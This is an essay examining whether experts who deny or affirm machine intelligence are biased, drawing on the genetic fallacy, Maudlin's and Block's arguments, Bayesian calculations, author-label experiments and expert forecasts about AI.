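The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because it came from a bad source. The chemist August Kekulé said he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream was not evidence about benzene's structure, but later experiments confirmed that the molecule is a ring.

The source of a belief can still matter. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but anyone who learns that the thermometer is stuck loses their reason for thinking so. A debunking argument treats a belief in the same way. Whoever makes one has to show that some influence produced the belief and would have done so whether or not the belief was true. If they succeed, the believer should find other support or give the belief up, but the argument gives them no reason to adopt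 the opposite belief.

A biased expert may still respond to evidence, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still rises when the room warms up. An expert's motives matter only to the extent that we have to take the expert's word. Levent Alpöge's employer stood to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that is no reason to doubt the proof, because several programs have checked it line by line.

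### Pride and generosity by this standard

To discredit the doubters' judgement, an accuser must show that they would deny machine intelligence even if machines had it. Wounded pride could make them do this, but writers have mostly inferred the pride from the denial. Chen and colleagues offer better evidence by pointing to a pattern in what sceptics say. They complain that the sceptics' hypotheses "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure a little beyond what machines have just done, which they call dogmatic.

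A record of shifting claims would be good evidence that a sceptic's verdict doesn't depend on the facts, but it matters which claims have shifted. Someone who once said that models couldn't solve olympiad problems, and now says that they can't run a company, has responded to the evidence about olympiads while still concluding that the models aren't intelligent. They could have a consistent reason for that conclusion, for instance that success by the wrong process was never enough. To show that their verdict doesn't depend on the facts, one would have to present them with evidence about the process and find that they ignored it.

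Gary Marcus is a useful test case because he has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of Lean with no generality. He said that nobody could tell without knowing how the system generated the proofs, how OpenAI had trained it and how often it failed. Three days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) addressed the last of these in *On mass-produced math*, reporting that the model had fully or partly solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had set it. A sceptic who names the evidence that would change his mind isn't treating his conclusion as fixed, although naming evidence is easy and how he responds to it is a better test.

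The charge of generosity faces a different difficulty, because an expert who wants many kinds of mind to count usually acts on that wish by adopting a broad definition. After that, the verdict on a machine depends on what the machine does. Michael Levin's definition covers flatworms, yet he still described the AI systems of his day as "meager". The wish has therefore influenced the definition, which isn't true or false in the way a belief is. A critic can only show that the definition is misleading, or useless for some purpose, and that means arguing about intelligence again.

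The financial version of the charge fits the standard better. If a spokesperson would announce the arrival of AGI regardless of what the machine could do, the announcement would be as worthless as evidence as a reading from a stuck thermometer. The machine might still be as good as the spokesperson said.

### Maudlin's fruit and Block's table

Chen and colleagues point out that we credit other people with intelligence because of how they behave, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous that knowing whether a human or a machine produced an answer is evidence, and that a person who uses it is reasoning properly.

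Maudlin compares judging whether a machine is intelligent to judging fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But if he knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that he might be looking at some of it, a quick look would no longer be enough, even though the apples looked the same as ever. Engineers have likewise spent years getting machines to produce the kind of text that intelligent people produce. Maudlin would be more willing to call a silicon-based alien intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so he isn't reserving the word for human beings, or even for life on Earth.

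Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment, which the philosopher Ned Block worked out in detail in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". In it, programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and a machine stores them in a table. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds one that opens with all three lines so far, and so on. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but it would only be looking things up, and whatever intelligence it displayed would be theirs. Maudlin concludes that behaviour alone can't define intelligence.

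Nobody could build the table. If the person can choose among 10,000 remarks at each turn, 20 turns allow 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants this and says, rightly, that it is irrelevant to what "intelligent" means. But the size of the table matters a great deal to what we should infer from a real machine's answers, because a real machine has to fit in a building and so can't deal with new questions by having stored the answers to all of them. *Against LLM reductionism* also describes networks, including Nanda's clock-face network, that learned general methods, which a table never does.

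Another reader asked Maudlin whether a machine could ever perform so well that he would call it intelligent on that basis alone. He answered "No, of course not", and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system that gives mostly good answers needn't be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which his opponents deny.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the case for AGI made in *Nature* to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what its states do, not what it is made of. But functionalists can also deny that Block's table is intelligent, because they care about how inner states cause one another as well as about the output, and nothing inside the table carries out any reasoning.

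### The same answer from a person and from a machine

Some invented numbers show how far Maudlin's point about evidence goes. Take some capacity, such as being able to follow an argument, and assume that any system that has it always answers well. Before hearing an answer, we think it 95 percent likely that a human has the capacity and 10 percent likely that a machine does. If a system without the capacity would do as well with probability q, then by Bayes' rule

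P(capacity | good answer) = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × q)

On a familiar question, which a system might answer by repeating something it has stored, q could be as high as 0.5. This gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5), or about 18 percent, for the machine. On a new problem, q might be only 0.01.

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 95% | 10% |
| After a good answer to a familiar question (q = 0.5) | 97% | 18% |
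| After a good answer to a new problem (q = 0.01) | 99.9% | 92% |

Someone who hears a person and a machine give the same good answer to a familiar question, and credits only the person with intelligence, has not made a mistake. A difference in verdicts is therefore not enough to show anthropocentric bias. But the numbers also limit Maudlin's reply, because the gap between person and machine nearly closes on a problem that an incapable system would almost never solve.

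Bias can still affect an expert's initial estimate. An expert who prizes human thought might start by putting the machine's chance of having the capacity at one in a thousand. Seeing it solve one new problem would then raise that estimate to only 9 percent. Seeing it solve a second problem, equally hard and unrelated to the first, would raise it to 91 percent. Two problems that can be solved with the same trick count as one. Only an expert who starts at exactly zero would never change their estimate, and that expert meets the standard for debunking, since they would deny the capacity whether or not the machine had it.

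The strength of the evidence also depends on which capacity is in question. Proving a new theorem is excellent evidence that a machine can do mathematics, but weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a machine that could do only mathematics could prove the theorem just as well.

### Explaining the machine away

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci sees a bigger difference between people and machines than Maudlin does. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) writes that we have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in humans, but that we do have one for language models, because engineers built them and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. He would accept a system as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

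No machine could pass that test, however intelligent it was, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Vannacci also assumes too quickly that the task engineers trained the model on reveals how the model performs it. As the addition networks show, a model trained only to predict answers may still have learned to work them out. Training now involves more than prediction, too. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* pointed out that models also practise on many new problems and learn from which attempts succeed.

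*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that attempts to debunk the belief that language models have minds tend to beg the question. Vannacci's letter does so by treating text prediction as an alternative to intelligence, when predicting text well might be one of the things that intelligence makes possible.

### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Marcus wrote a fuller reply with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan. A short version appeared in *Nature*. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, combines a conceptual claim about process with several empirical claims about what language models can do.

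The conceptual claim is that success on tests doesn't establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a summary quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro writes of "totally different epistemic pipelines". In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it would be wrong to infer abstraction or flexible reasoning from this. They also cite a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

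This is Block's point without the impossible table, and it is correct. The news study is an odd illustration of it, though, because the researchers could tell that the processes differed from differences in behaviour, once they looked at confidence and reasons as well as ratings. That supports more thorough tests of behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying process supports judgement or reliable generalisation, since similar behaviour on a hard new problem can give a lot of insight.

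They also say that claims of AGI depend on weakening the term, which originally meant flexible and robust competence across many environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. That definition fits badly with their claim about process, because Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the rewards an agent earns, however it earns them. A lookup table that earned the same rewards would get the same score.

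Quattrociocchi and colleagues made empirical claims about the systems of early 2026. They wrote that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning, lack persistent goals, and depend heavily on people to formulate tasks and to evaluate and correct the results. By then, models had solved a few of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed this to fast search and the recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

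That was a fair description in February. In a paper that a reader quoted on Leiter Reports, researchers who had just tried AI on these problems said that "the right expert" could easily have dealt with any of the open questions the AI answered. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing.

The objection that AI was solving problems mathematicians had left open through lack of interest did not stay fair for long. De Toffoli and Duede recount that in May AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, and that in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. The October results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Leech and colleagues put at least three of these results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in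 mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had certainly not neglected, followed in November.

It is harder to say whether the proofs only recombine known techniques. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on the mathematician Terence Tao for that claim about the Erdős problems. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) says that, on very early analysis, the Riemann proof appears to use "the full power" of modern work in arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a vast project that connects number theory with other fields. That could be recombination, but on a scale that no person had managed. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) credits all 372 of the October papers with "clever new ideas". Marcus objected in November that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had introduced no new techniques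 or concepts. It is early to expect any, since Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Mathematicians also spend much of their time recombining known techniques, so anyone making this criticism needs to explain what mathematicians do that the machine doesn't.

The claim about human help is also much weaker now, at least in mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results. Somebody still chose the problems, and the model made no progress on about nine in ten of them. The Riemann proof took months of guidance from Alpöge, and Marcus argues that AGI would not have needed a human to guide the process. But doctoral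 students also need guidance from supervisors, and this doesn't mean they lack general intelligence. The claim holds up best in the form given by VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which is that people still set the agenda and have to make sense of what the machines return.

On long tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, though the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well when a program can recognise success automatically, and is harder to apply to something like choosing a new research direction. So the claim looks out of date for programming and mathematics, but still has a good deal of truth for work where success is hard to define. The lack of persistent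 goals may be partly the companies' choice. The same commenter on Leiter Reports suggested that they want predictable products and would regard a model with its own goals as a safety risk.

No theorem can refute the conceptual claim, since different processes can produce the same behaviour. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also think that the process at work is statistical approximation, which they expect to break down on new problems. Each success on a new problem either makes that description less likely or shows that statistical approximation can do more than they supposed.

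### A definition that refers to human beings

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later they say that critics who require a body show an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story found this puzzling, in another comment on Daily Nous. If the definition refers to human abilities, someone who checks a machine against those abilities is only applying the definition, and controlling one's movements seems to be one of those abilities. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still not have AGI as defined.

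Story is right about the accusation, because a definition in terms of human abilities gives a reason to apply human standards. Chen and his co-authors' best answer is that the informal definition was only a starting point. They then refine the concept by considering cases from Einstein to aliens and oracles, and conclude, as Johnson reports, that many qualities we associate with human cognition are inessential. Even the informal definition is limited to "almost all" abilities and to "cognitive" ones, so a machine that couldn't catch a ball might still qualify.

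If they refine the concept of intelligence until it requires nothing that machines can't do, a critic will suspect that they dropped the requirement of a body because machines don't have one. They use the examples of Stephen Hawking and an alien that communicates by radio to argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, replied that these examples show at most that such beings could be intelligent, and that *general* intelligence may require more, such as adapting to feedback from one's surroundings.

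It helps to ask how much of what people can do a machine can also do, and to ask separately whether it is intelligent in some way of its own. Comparing the machine with humans is the right way to answer the first question, but using that comparison to answer the second needs a defence. Even the first question may have no single answer. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. It also criticises Chen and his co-authors for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of robots in films.

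### Intelligence as a term of praise

Because "intelligent" is partly a term of praise, an expert might keep it for humans because they think human thought has a special worth. If the expert says so openly, they are expressing a value, and no further evidence about the machine will correct them. A critic who accuses them of pride is then in effect saying that he or she doesn't share their values. The accusation is a charge of bias only if the expert presents their refusal to call the machine intelligent as a discovery about the machine.

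In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent. He thinks usage will decide the matter. The meanings of words broaden over time. "Computer" used to mean a person who calculates, and people call their phones smart without believing that they are.

Rapaport also distinguishes two kinds of judge, which may explain some of the disagreement between experts and everyone else. A credulous judge has a friendly chat with the machine and unintentionally compares it with ordinary people. An incredulous judge, typically an AI expert, probes it aggressively and compares it with an ideally intelligent human, who has most or all of the features that experts associate with intelligence. The same machine can pass with one judge and fail with the other even if neither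 is biased. The expert ought to mention, though, that many people would also fail by the expert's standard.

The word "intelligent" describes as well as praises, so people can be experts on whether it applies. A machine that fails at everything isn't intelligent, however much someone admires it. The best way to deal with the value judgement in the word is to ask what the verdict is for. A hospital considering relying on a model needs to know how often it makes mistakes and whether it is less confident when it does. A parliament considering rights for machines would have to find out whether they are sentient. Neither needs to decide first how to use the word "intelligent".

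Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, said in the discussion there that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written opinions, and judges often leave out of their opinions what actually influenced them, such as their views on economic policy. Another participant asked whether that made the models unintelligent or merely ignorant. Leiter answered that it made them less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. A client who wants to know how a court will rule doesn't have to decide whether the models are unintelligent or ignorant, and can ask a lawyer who knows the judge.

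## Experiments on bias in judging machines

Psychologists have measured several of the biases that experts accuse one another of. They mostly tested members of the public, and they rarely asked participants directly whether a machine was intelligent.

### Being human and being intelligent

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known experiments on how people respond when machines acquire human abilities. After AlphaGo's victories, they noticed that people often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what the program couldn't do. In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they listed ten human attributes that AI appeared to share, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that appeared distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people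 supported the division. About 800 other people then read an article, half on "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half on the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute on the two lists was to being human.

Readers of the AI article rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human than readers of the tree article did. Merely telling people that AI was advancing had the same result. Santoro and Monin called this "the AI effect", but it concerns what people count as human, whereas the AI effect in the history of the field concerns what people count as intelligent. Someone can think love is more essential than logic to being human and still think a machine that proves theorems is intelligent.

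Santoro and Monin also predicted that readers of the AI article would play down the shared attributes, but the readers did not. This counts against the simplest version of the pride account, in which people who feel threatened decide that the ability never mattered. Logic, language and memory are a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and these readers considered them as essential as ever. The study's findings might still apply to an expert who defines intelligence by whatever makes humans special. A researcher could test this by having participants read the same two articles and then asking them whether a particular machine is intelligent.

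The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, Santoro and Monin wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. A smaller study from the ChatGPT period had a different result. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about their capacities to act and to feel, before and after they read a language model's answers. Afterwards, people rated their own capacities higher but thought them less unique to humans. The sample was 133 people, according to pilyoung in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. There was no comparison group, so the ratings may have changed partly because people answered the same questions twice. The two findings are compatible, since an attribute can be essential to humans without being unique to them,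 as having a heart is.

### The same work under two labels

Other experiments test the charge of bias more directly by keeping a piece of work the same and changing only who people believe made it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI-powered marketing software had.

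The AI label lowered ratings of the slogans' creativity and persuasiveness by about 0.11 standard deviations in the two countries together. In the American sample alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the AI label about 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent if the label made no difference. But the AI label lowered people's trust in the author's ability to write good slogans by 0.37 standard deviations, more than three times as much. Judgements about intelligence are judgements of the author, so the label may affect them more than it affects judgements of the work. The loss of trust is also harder to call a bias, because someone might reasonably expect less of marketing software than of a professional, whatever these three slogans were like.

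The largest set of experiments on creative writing, by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans, had 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The participants read writing by ChatGPT, and some learned that an AI had written it. Learning this lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

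Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect. They asked 254 readers to rate a very short story by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a scale of 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's name and 4.37 with no author. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, close to what Nikolova and colleagues found, so the two studies don't really conflict. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations takes about 1,300 people under each label, and Todasco and Cesare had about 80.

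Their study also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve pride. Readers guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-written, and those who guessed longer times tended to enjoy it more. People may value work less when they think it took little effort. Better evidence for pride comes from four experiments by Millet and colleagues on music, paintings and posters, which Nikolova and colleagues summarise. The AI label lowered people's opinion of the work more if they believed that only humans can be creative. But these people might just have been applying that belief, without feeling threatened.

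Attitudes to AI also affected whether Todasco and Cesare's readers would recommend the story. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the story when it was labelled as human-written, and readers with a high opinion did not. An average can therefore hide opposite biases. If half the experts in a survey underrated machines and half overrated them by the same amount, their average would look unbiased.

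### Swapping the labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, added a condition with false labels. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of those styles. The study's 556 participants compared pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better fitted the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the two labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table gives the share of choices that went to the passage GPT-4 actually wrote.

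| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. Averaged across the two labelled conditions, people chose GPT-4's passages 54.7 percent of the time, almost the same as with no labels. The labels therefore shifted choices by about the same amount in either direction, and people's slight preference for GPT-4's passages came from the passages themselves. However, the human label also named a celebrated author, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", only on the AI models, where the bias was about as large as before.

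The labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as they shifted people's. A language model has no human distinction to protect, so wounded pride can't be the direct cause. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the prejudice from human culture during training. If so, pride may have helped create the prejudice, but a person could also learn from other people to mark down machines without sharing the motive. An expert's bias against machines is therefore weak evidence that the expert is motivated by pride.

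### Blind comparisons

A label experiment measures how much the label matters, not how good machines are. Raj makes this point about the experiments run with Berg and Seamans, in which the writing was always the same. To compare machines with people, judges have to see the work of both without knowing which is which.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports such a comparison, with 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers had a six- to eightfold preference for the human prose. The other readers preferred the AI's writing for quality and had no clear preference on how well the writing matched the intended style. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more. On quality, their agreement was 0.41, compared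 with 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody saw a label, so the trained readers may have noticed faults that the others missed. They may also have recognised the AI's style and disliked it for that reason.

Readers began to prefer the AI's writing once it was trained on books by the authors it was imitating. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 writers who had judged such prose and then learned that they had preferred an AI's piece. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. They also began to describe the purpose of writing less as aesthetic quality and more as process and intention.

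Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing experts changing a standard. The writers committed to a judgement before they knew the source, and gave a different account of what matters after they learned it. But the study has no comparison group of writers who learned that their favourite was by a human. A writer may also have cared about intention all along and had no reason to mention it until a machine wrote well without any obvious intention.

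Judges may still recognise a machine's work when the label is removed. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, expert graders marked answers to medical school questions by students and by Microsoft's Copilot. On most questions Copilot scored as high as the students or higher, and the graders identified the source only 53 percent of the time, so recognition can't have affected the marks much. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three experienced liver surgeons gave texts by AI an average grade of 2.64 and texts by surgeons 1.87, on the German scale where 1 is best. But they recognised 73 percent of the AI texts. Two of the AI programs also left out references that the prompt required, so it's impossible to tell from the marks alone how much the surgeons were penalising faults and how much the source. Other professionals are worse at spotting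 AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones.

Asking judges afterwards which texts they thought a machine had written doesn't solve the problem either. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 230 people read ten poems without authors' names, rated each one and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. When people love a piece of AI art, they tend to think a human made it. So judges who give low marks to the texts they think a machine wrote may have guessed "machine" because they disliked those texts.

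### Machines that seem to have feelings

So far the bias has mostly gone against machines, but Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that an impressive machine can lower people's opinion of other people. They showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or running and jumping over obstacles. Both groups read the same description of the robot. Those who saw it dance were more willing, by 0.38 standard deviations, to support harsh treatment of workers, such as housing them in tiny capsule rooms or replacing their meals with shakes.

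Kim and McGill propose that a robot with apparent feelings seems to belong to the same category as people. Because it seems less human than a person, including it lowers the average for the category, and people in general come to seem a little less human. In a second experiment, with 451 people, the dancing robot made viewers see others as less human by 0.32 standard deviations. When the description added that the robot had superhuman vision, including X-ray and infrared, viewers instead saw others as more human, by 0.37 standard deviations. They apparently then treated the robot as a different kind of thing and contrasted people with it. In a third experiment, with 651 people, an AI therapist that responded to emotions had the dehumanising effect, but the effect of a brilliant medical diagnosis program did not differ from that of a simple program that summarised questionnaires.

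The reversal may explain why reading about AI made Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on distinctively human attributes, since an article on a technological revolution emphasises what machines can do that people can't. It is much less clear what to expect from current models, which respond to feelings in conversation and also prove theorems that no person could. Kim and McGill also checked whether viewers felt threatened, but this did not account for their results.

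A less prominent result of their first experiment bears more directly on intelligence. Viewers of the dance rated the robot 0.48 standard deviations higher on "agency", which covers intentions and thought. This looks like anthropomorphic bias, because dancing resembles something people do for pleasure, which is poor evidence of how well a robot thinks. But the videos were different, so viewers may have had a sensible reason to think that dancing takes more planning than jumping over boxes. The effect is more than four times as large as that of the AI label on Nikolova and colleagues' slogans, but the tasks are too different for this to show that people overrate machines more than they underrate them.

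### What the experimenter expects

A person who expects a certain result can also change the performance being judged. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of experts correctly concluded that there was no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had some questioners ask Hans questions without knowing the answers. Hans was right about 89 percent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 6 percent when the questioner didn't. Questioners who knew the answer unknowingly made tiny movements of the head and body when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he had learned to stop when he saw them.

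In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode showed that researchers' expectations could affect how well rats performed in a maze. They gave 12 psychology students five rats each and told half of them that their rats came from a strain that was "bright" at mazes, and the other half that theirs were "dull". In fact they had assigned ordinary rats at random. Over five days with ten trials a day, the "bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct choices a day and the "dull" ones 1.54. Students who believed their rats were bright said they handled them more, and more gently, which may be why those rats did better.

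The wording of a question can reveal the expected answer to a language model, even though the model can't see the questioner's face. This happened when Lemoine asked LaMDA about sentience. Someone who expects a model to succeed may also rewrite a prompt that failed or add a few examples, while someone who expects it to fail may move on to the next question. Lampinen's work on nested sentences showed that a few examples can make a large difference. This kind of bias enters the transcript before anyone judges it, so hiding the labels from the judges doesn't remove it.

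### From the public to experts

Training may not protect experts from these biases. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) were very familiar with computers and AI, but labels saying who had written an argument still affected their judgements of whether it contained a fallacy. Confidence in a skill may strengthen the bias. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people rated essays and stories written with different amounts of help from ChatGPT, and raters who were confident about their own writing were harsher on pieces with AI help. However, trained readers agree with one another far more than the public does, which suggests that they pay more attention to the text and might need labels less.

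The effect of a label depends on the kind of judgement as well as on the judge. Labels can bias judgements most when nobody can check the answer, as with slogans and prose, and hardly at all when the answer is a proof in Lean. An expert deciding whether a machine is intelligent has good evidence about what it can do but no agreed way to check the verdict, so the label effect is probably somewhere between the two. This is a guess based on the nature of the task, because the trained judges in these studies rated prose, exam answers and medical reviews, and nobody asked them how intelligent the author was.

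### A decisive experiment

A researcher could put that question to experts by combining Haverals and Martin's swapped labels with the precautions the other studies suggest. People and machines would work on the same unfamiliar problems, with the same instructions and practice. Assistants would run every session from a fixed script, without knowing the answers or which results the researcher hoped for. An editor would put the transcripts into one format, and a separate group of readers would guess the source of each. The researcher would keep only the transcripts whose source these readers could not identify. This would exclude anything that only a machine could produce, such as a proof of 250,000 pages, so the experiment could measure bias only where human and machine work overlap.

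The judges would be AI researchers, cognitive scientists, linguists, students of animal behaviour and philosophers of mind. Weeks earlier, in an apparently unrelated survey, they would answer questions about how highly they value human thought, how much they want other kinds of mind to count as intelligent, and whether they have money or a reputation at stake. They would then read transcripts with no label, a true label or a false one. For each, they would first say whether the solution was correct and how much intelligence the transcript itself showed, and finally how intelligent they thought the solver was, all things considered. An expert may reasonably use the label to answer the last question, as Maudlin argued with his imitation fruit, but not the first two.

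For any group of experts, the bias would be

label effect = average rating labelled "human" − average rating labelled "machine"

with the same transcripts under both labels. If self-regard is the cause, the effect should be positive and largest among experts who prize human thought most, especially on problems from their own field. If experts are too generous because they want many kinds of mind to count, those with the strongest wish should have a negative effect, rating the same transcript higher when they believe a machine produced it. If experts disagree just as much without labels, most of their disagreement comes from different standards or different readings of the evidence.

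Detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would require 2,600 people if each judged one transcript. If each expert judged 20, half under each label, about 130 experts would be enough, assuming that the label affects them all equally and their ratings are otherwise independent. Real experts would vary, so the study would need more, and comparing five fields would require roughly that many in each. Judges who see both labels may also guess the experiment's purpose, which is why Haverals and Martin showed each person only one kind of labelling.

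For experts who judge intelligence by the process used to solve a problem, the researcher could replace the transcripts with a short description of a method, such as memorising common cases and working out the rest by a general rule. Half of these experts would read that the description came from a study of people, and half that it came from a study of a neural network. An expert who cares only about the process should give the same rating in either case.

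## What experts have said and predicted, and how it turned out

Nobody has run that experiment on experts, but experts have made public predictions about machines for nearly seventy years, and anyone can compare those predictions with what happened.

Forecasts can be checked for bias by averaging their errors, where each error is the actual result minus the predicted one. Suppose someone predicts that machines will score 30, 50 and 70 percent on three tests, and they score 40, 45 and 65. All three forecasts are wrong, but the errors are +10, −5 and −5, which average zero. If the machines had scored 40, 60 and 80, the average error would be +10, and the forecaster would seem to underestimate machines. Random errors tend to cancel out over many forecasts, but a bias still shows in the average.

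A forecaster with no bias is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance of being too low on all of n questions is

P(all too low) = (1/2)ⁿ

If experts are equally likely to guess too high or too low, the chance that they guess too low on all of ten independent questions is about 1 in 1,000. But questions about AI are rarely independent. One better training method can raise the scores on ten tests at once, and then ten errors are little more evidence of bias than one. Famous forecasts are also a poor sample, because people repeat the ones that turned out to be embarrassing. The best evidence comes from several years of forecasts on lists of questions that were fixed in advance.

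Even if experts' predictions clearly tend to err in one direction, that doesn't show why. Only claims with a date and a measurable outcome can be checked against what happened, which excludes much of what experts say about intelligence.

### What surveys have asked

The figure that sceptics quote most often comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran of its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students, and 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body, so the 76 percent may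 be based on far fewer than 475 answers.

The AAAI question is about a method, so a researcher could think that scaling will never produce AGI and still regard existing machines as intelligent, or expect AGI soon from some other technique. The forecast is also hard to check now, because companies have not only scaled up the systems of early 2025 but also trained models on problems whose answers a program can verify, and given them tools. In the same survey, 61.8 percent of respondents said that at least half of a machine with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic. That answer is hard to check too. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, which is a symbolic system, but nobody has a good way of deciding what percentage of the work to credit to Lean.

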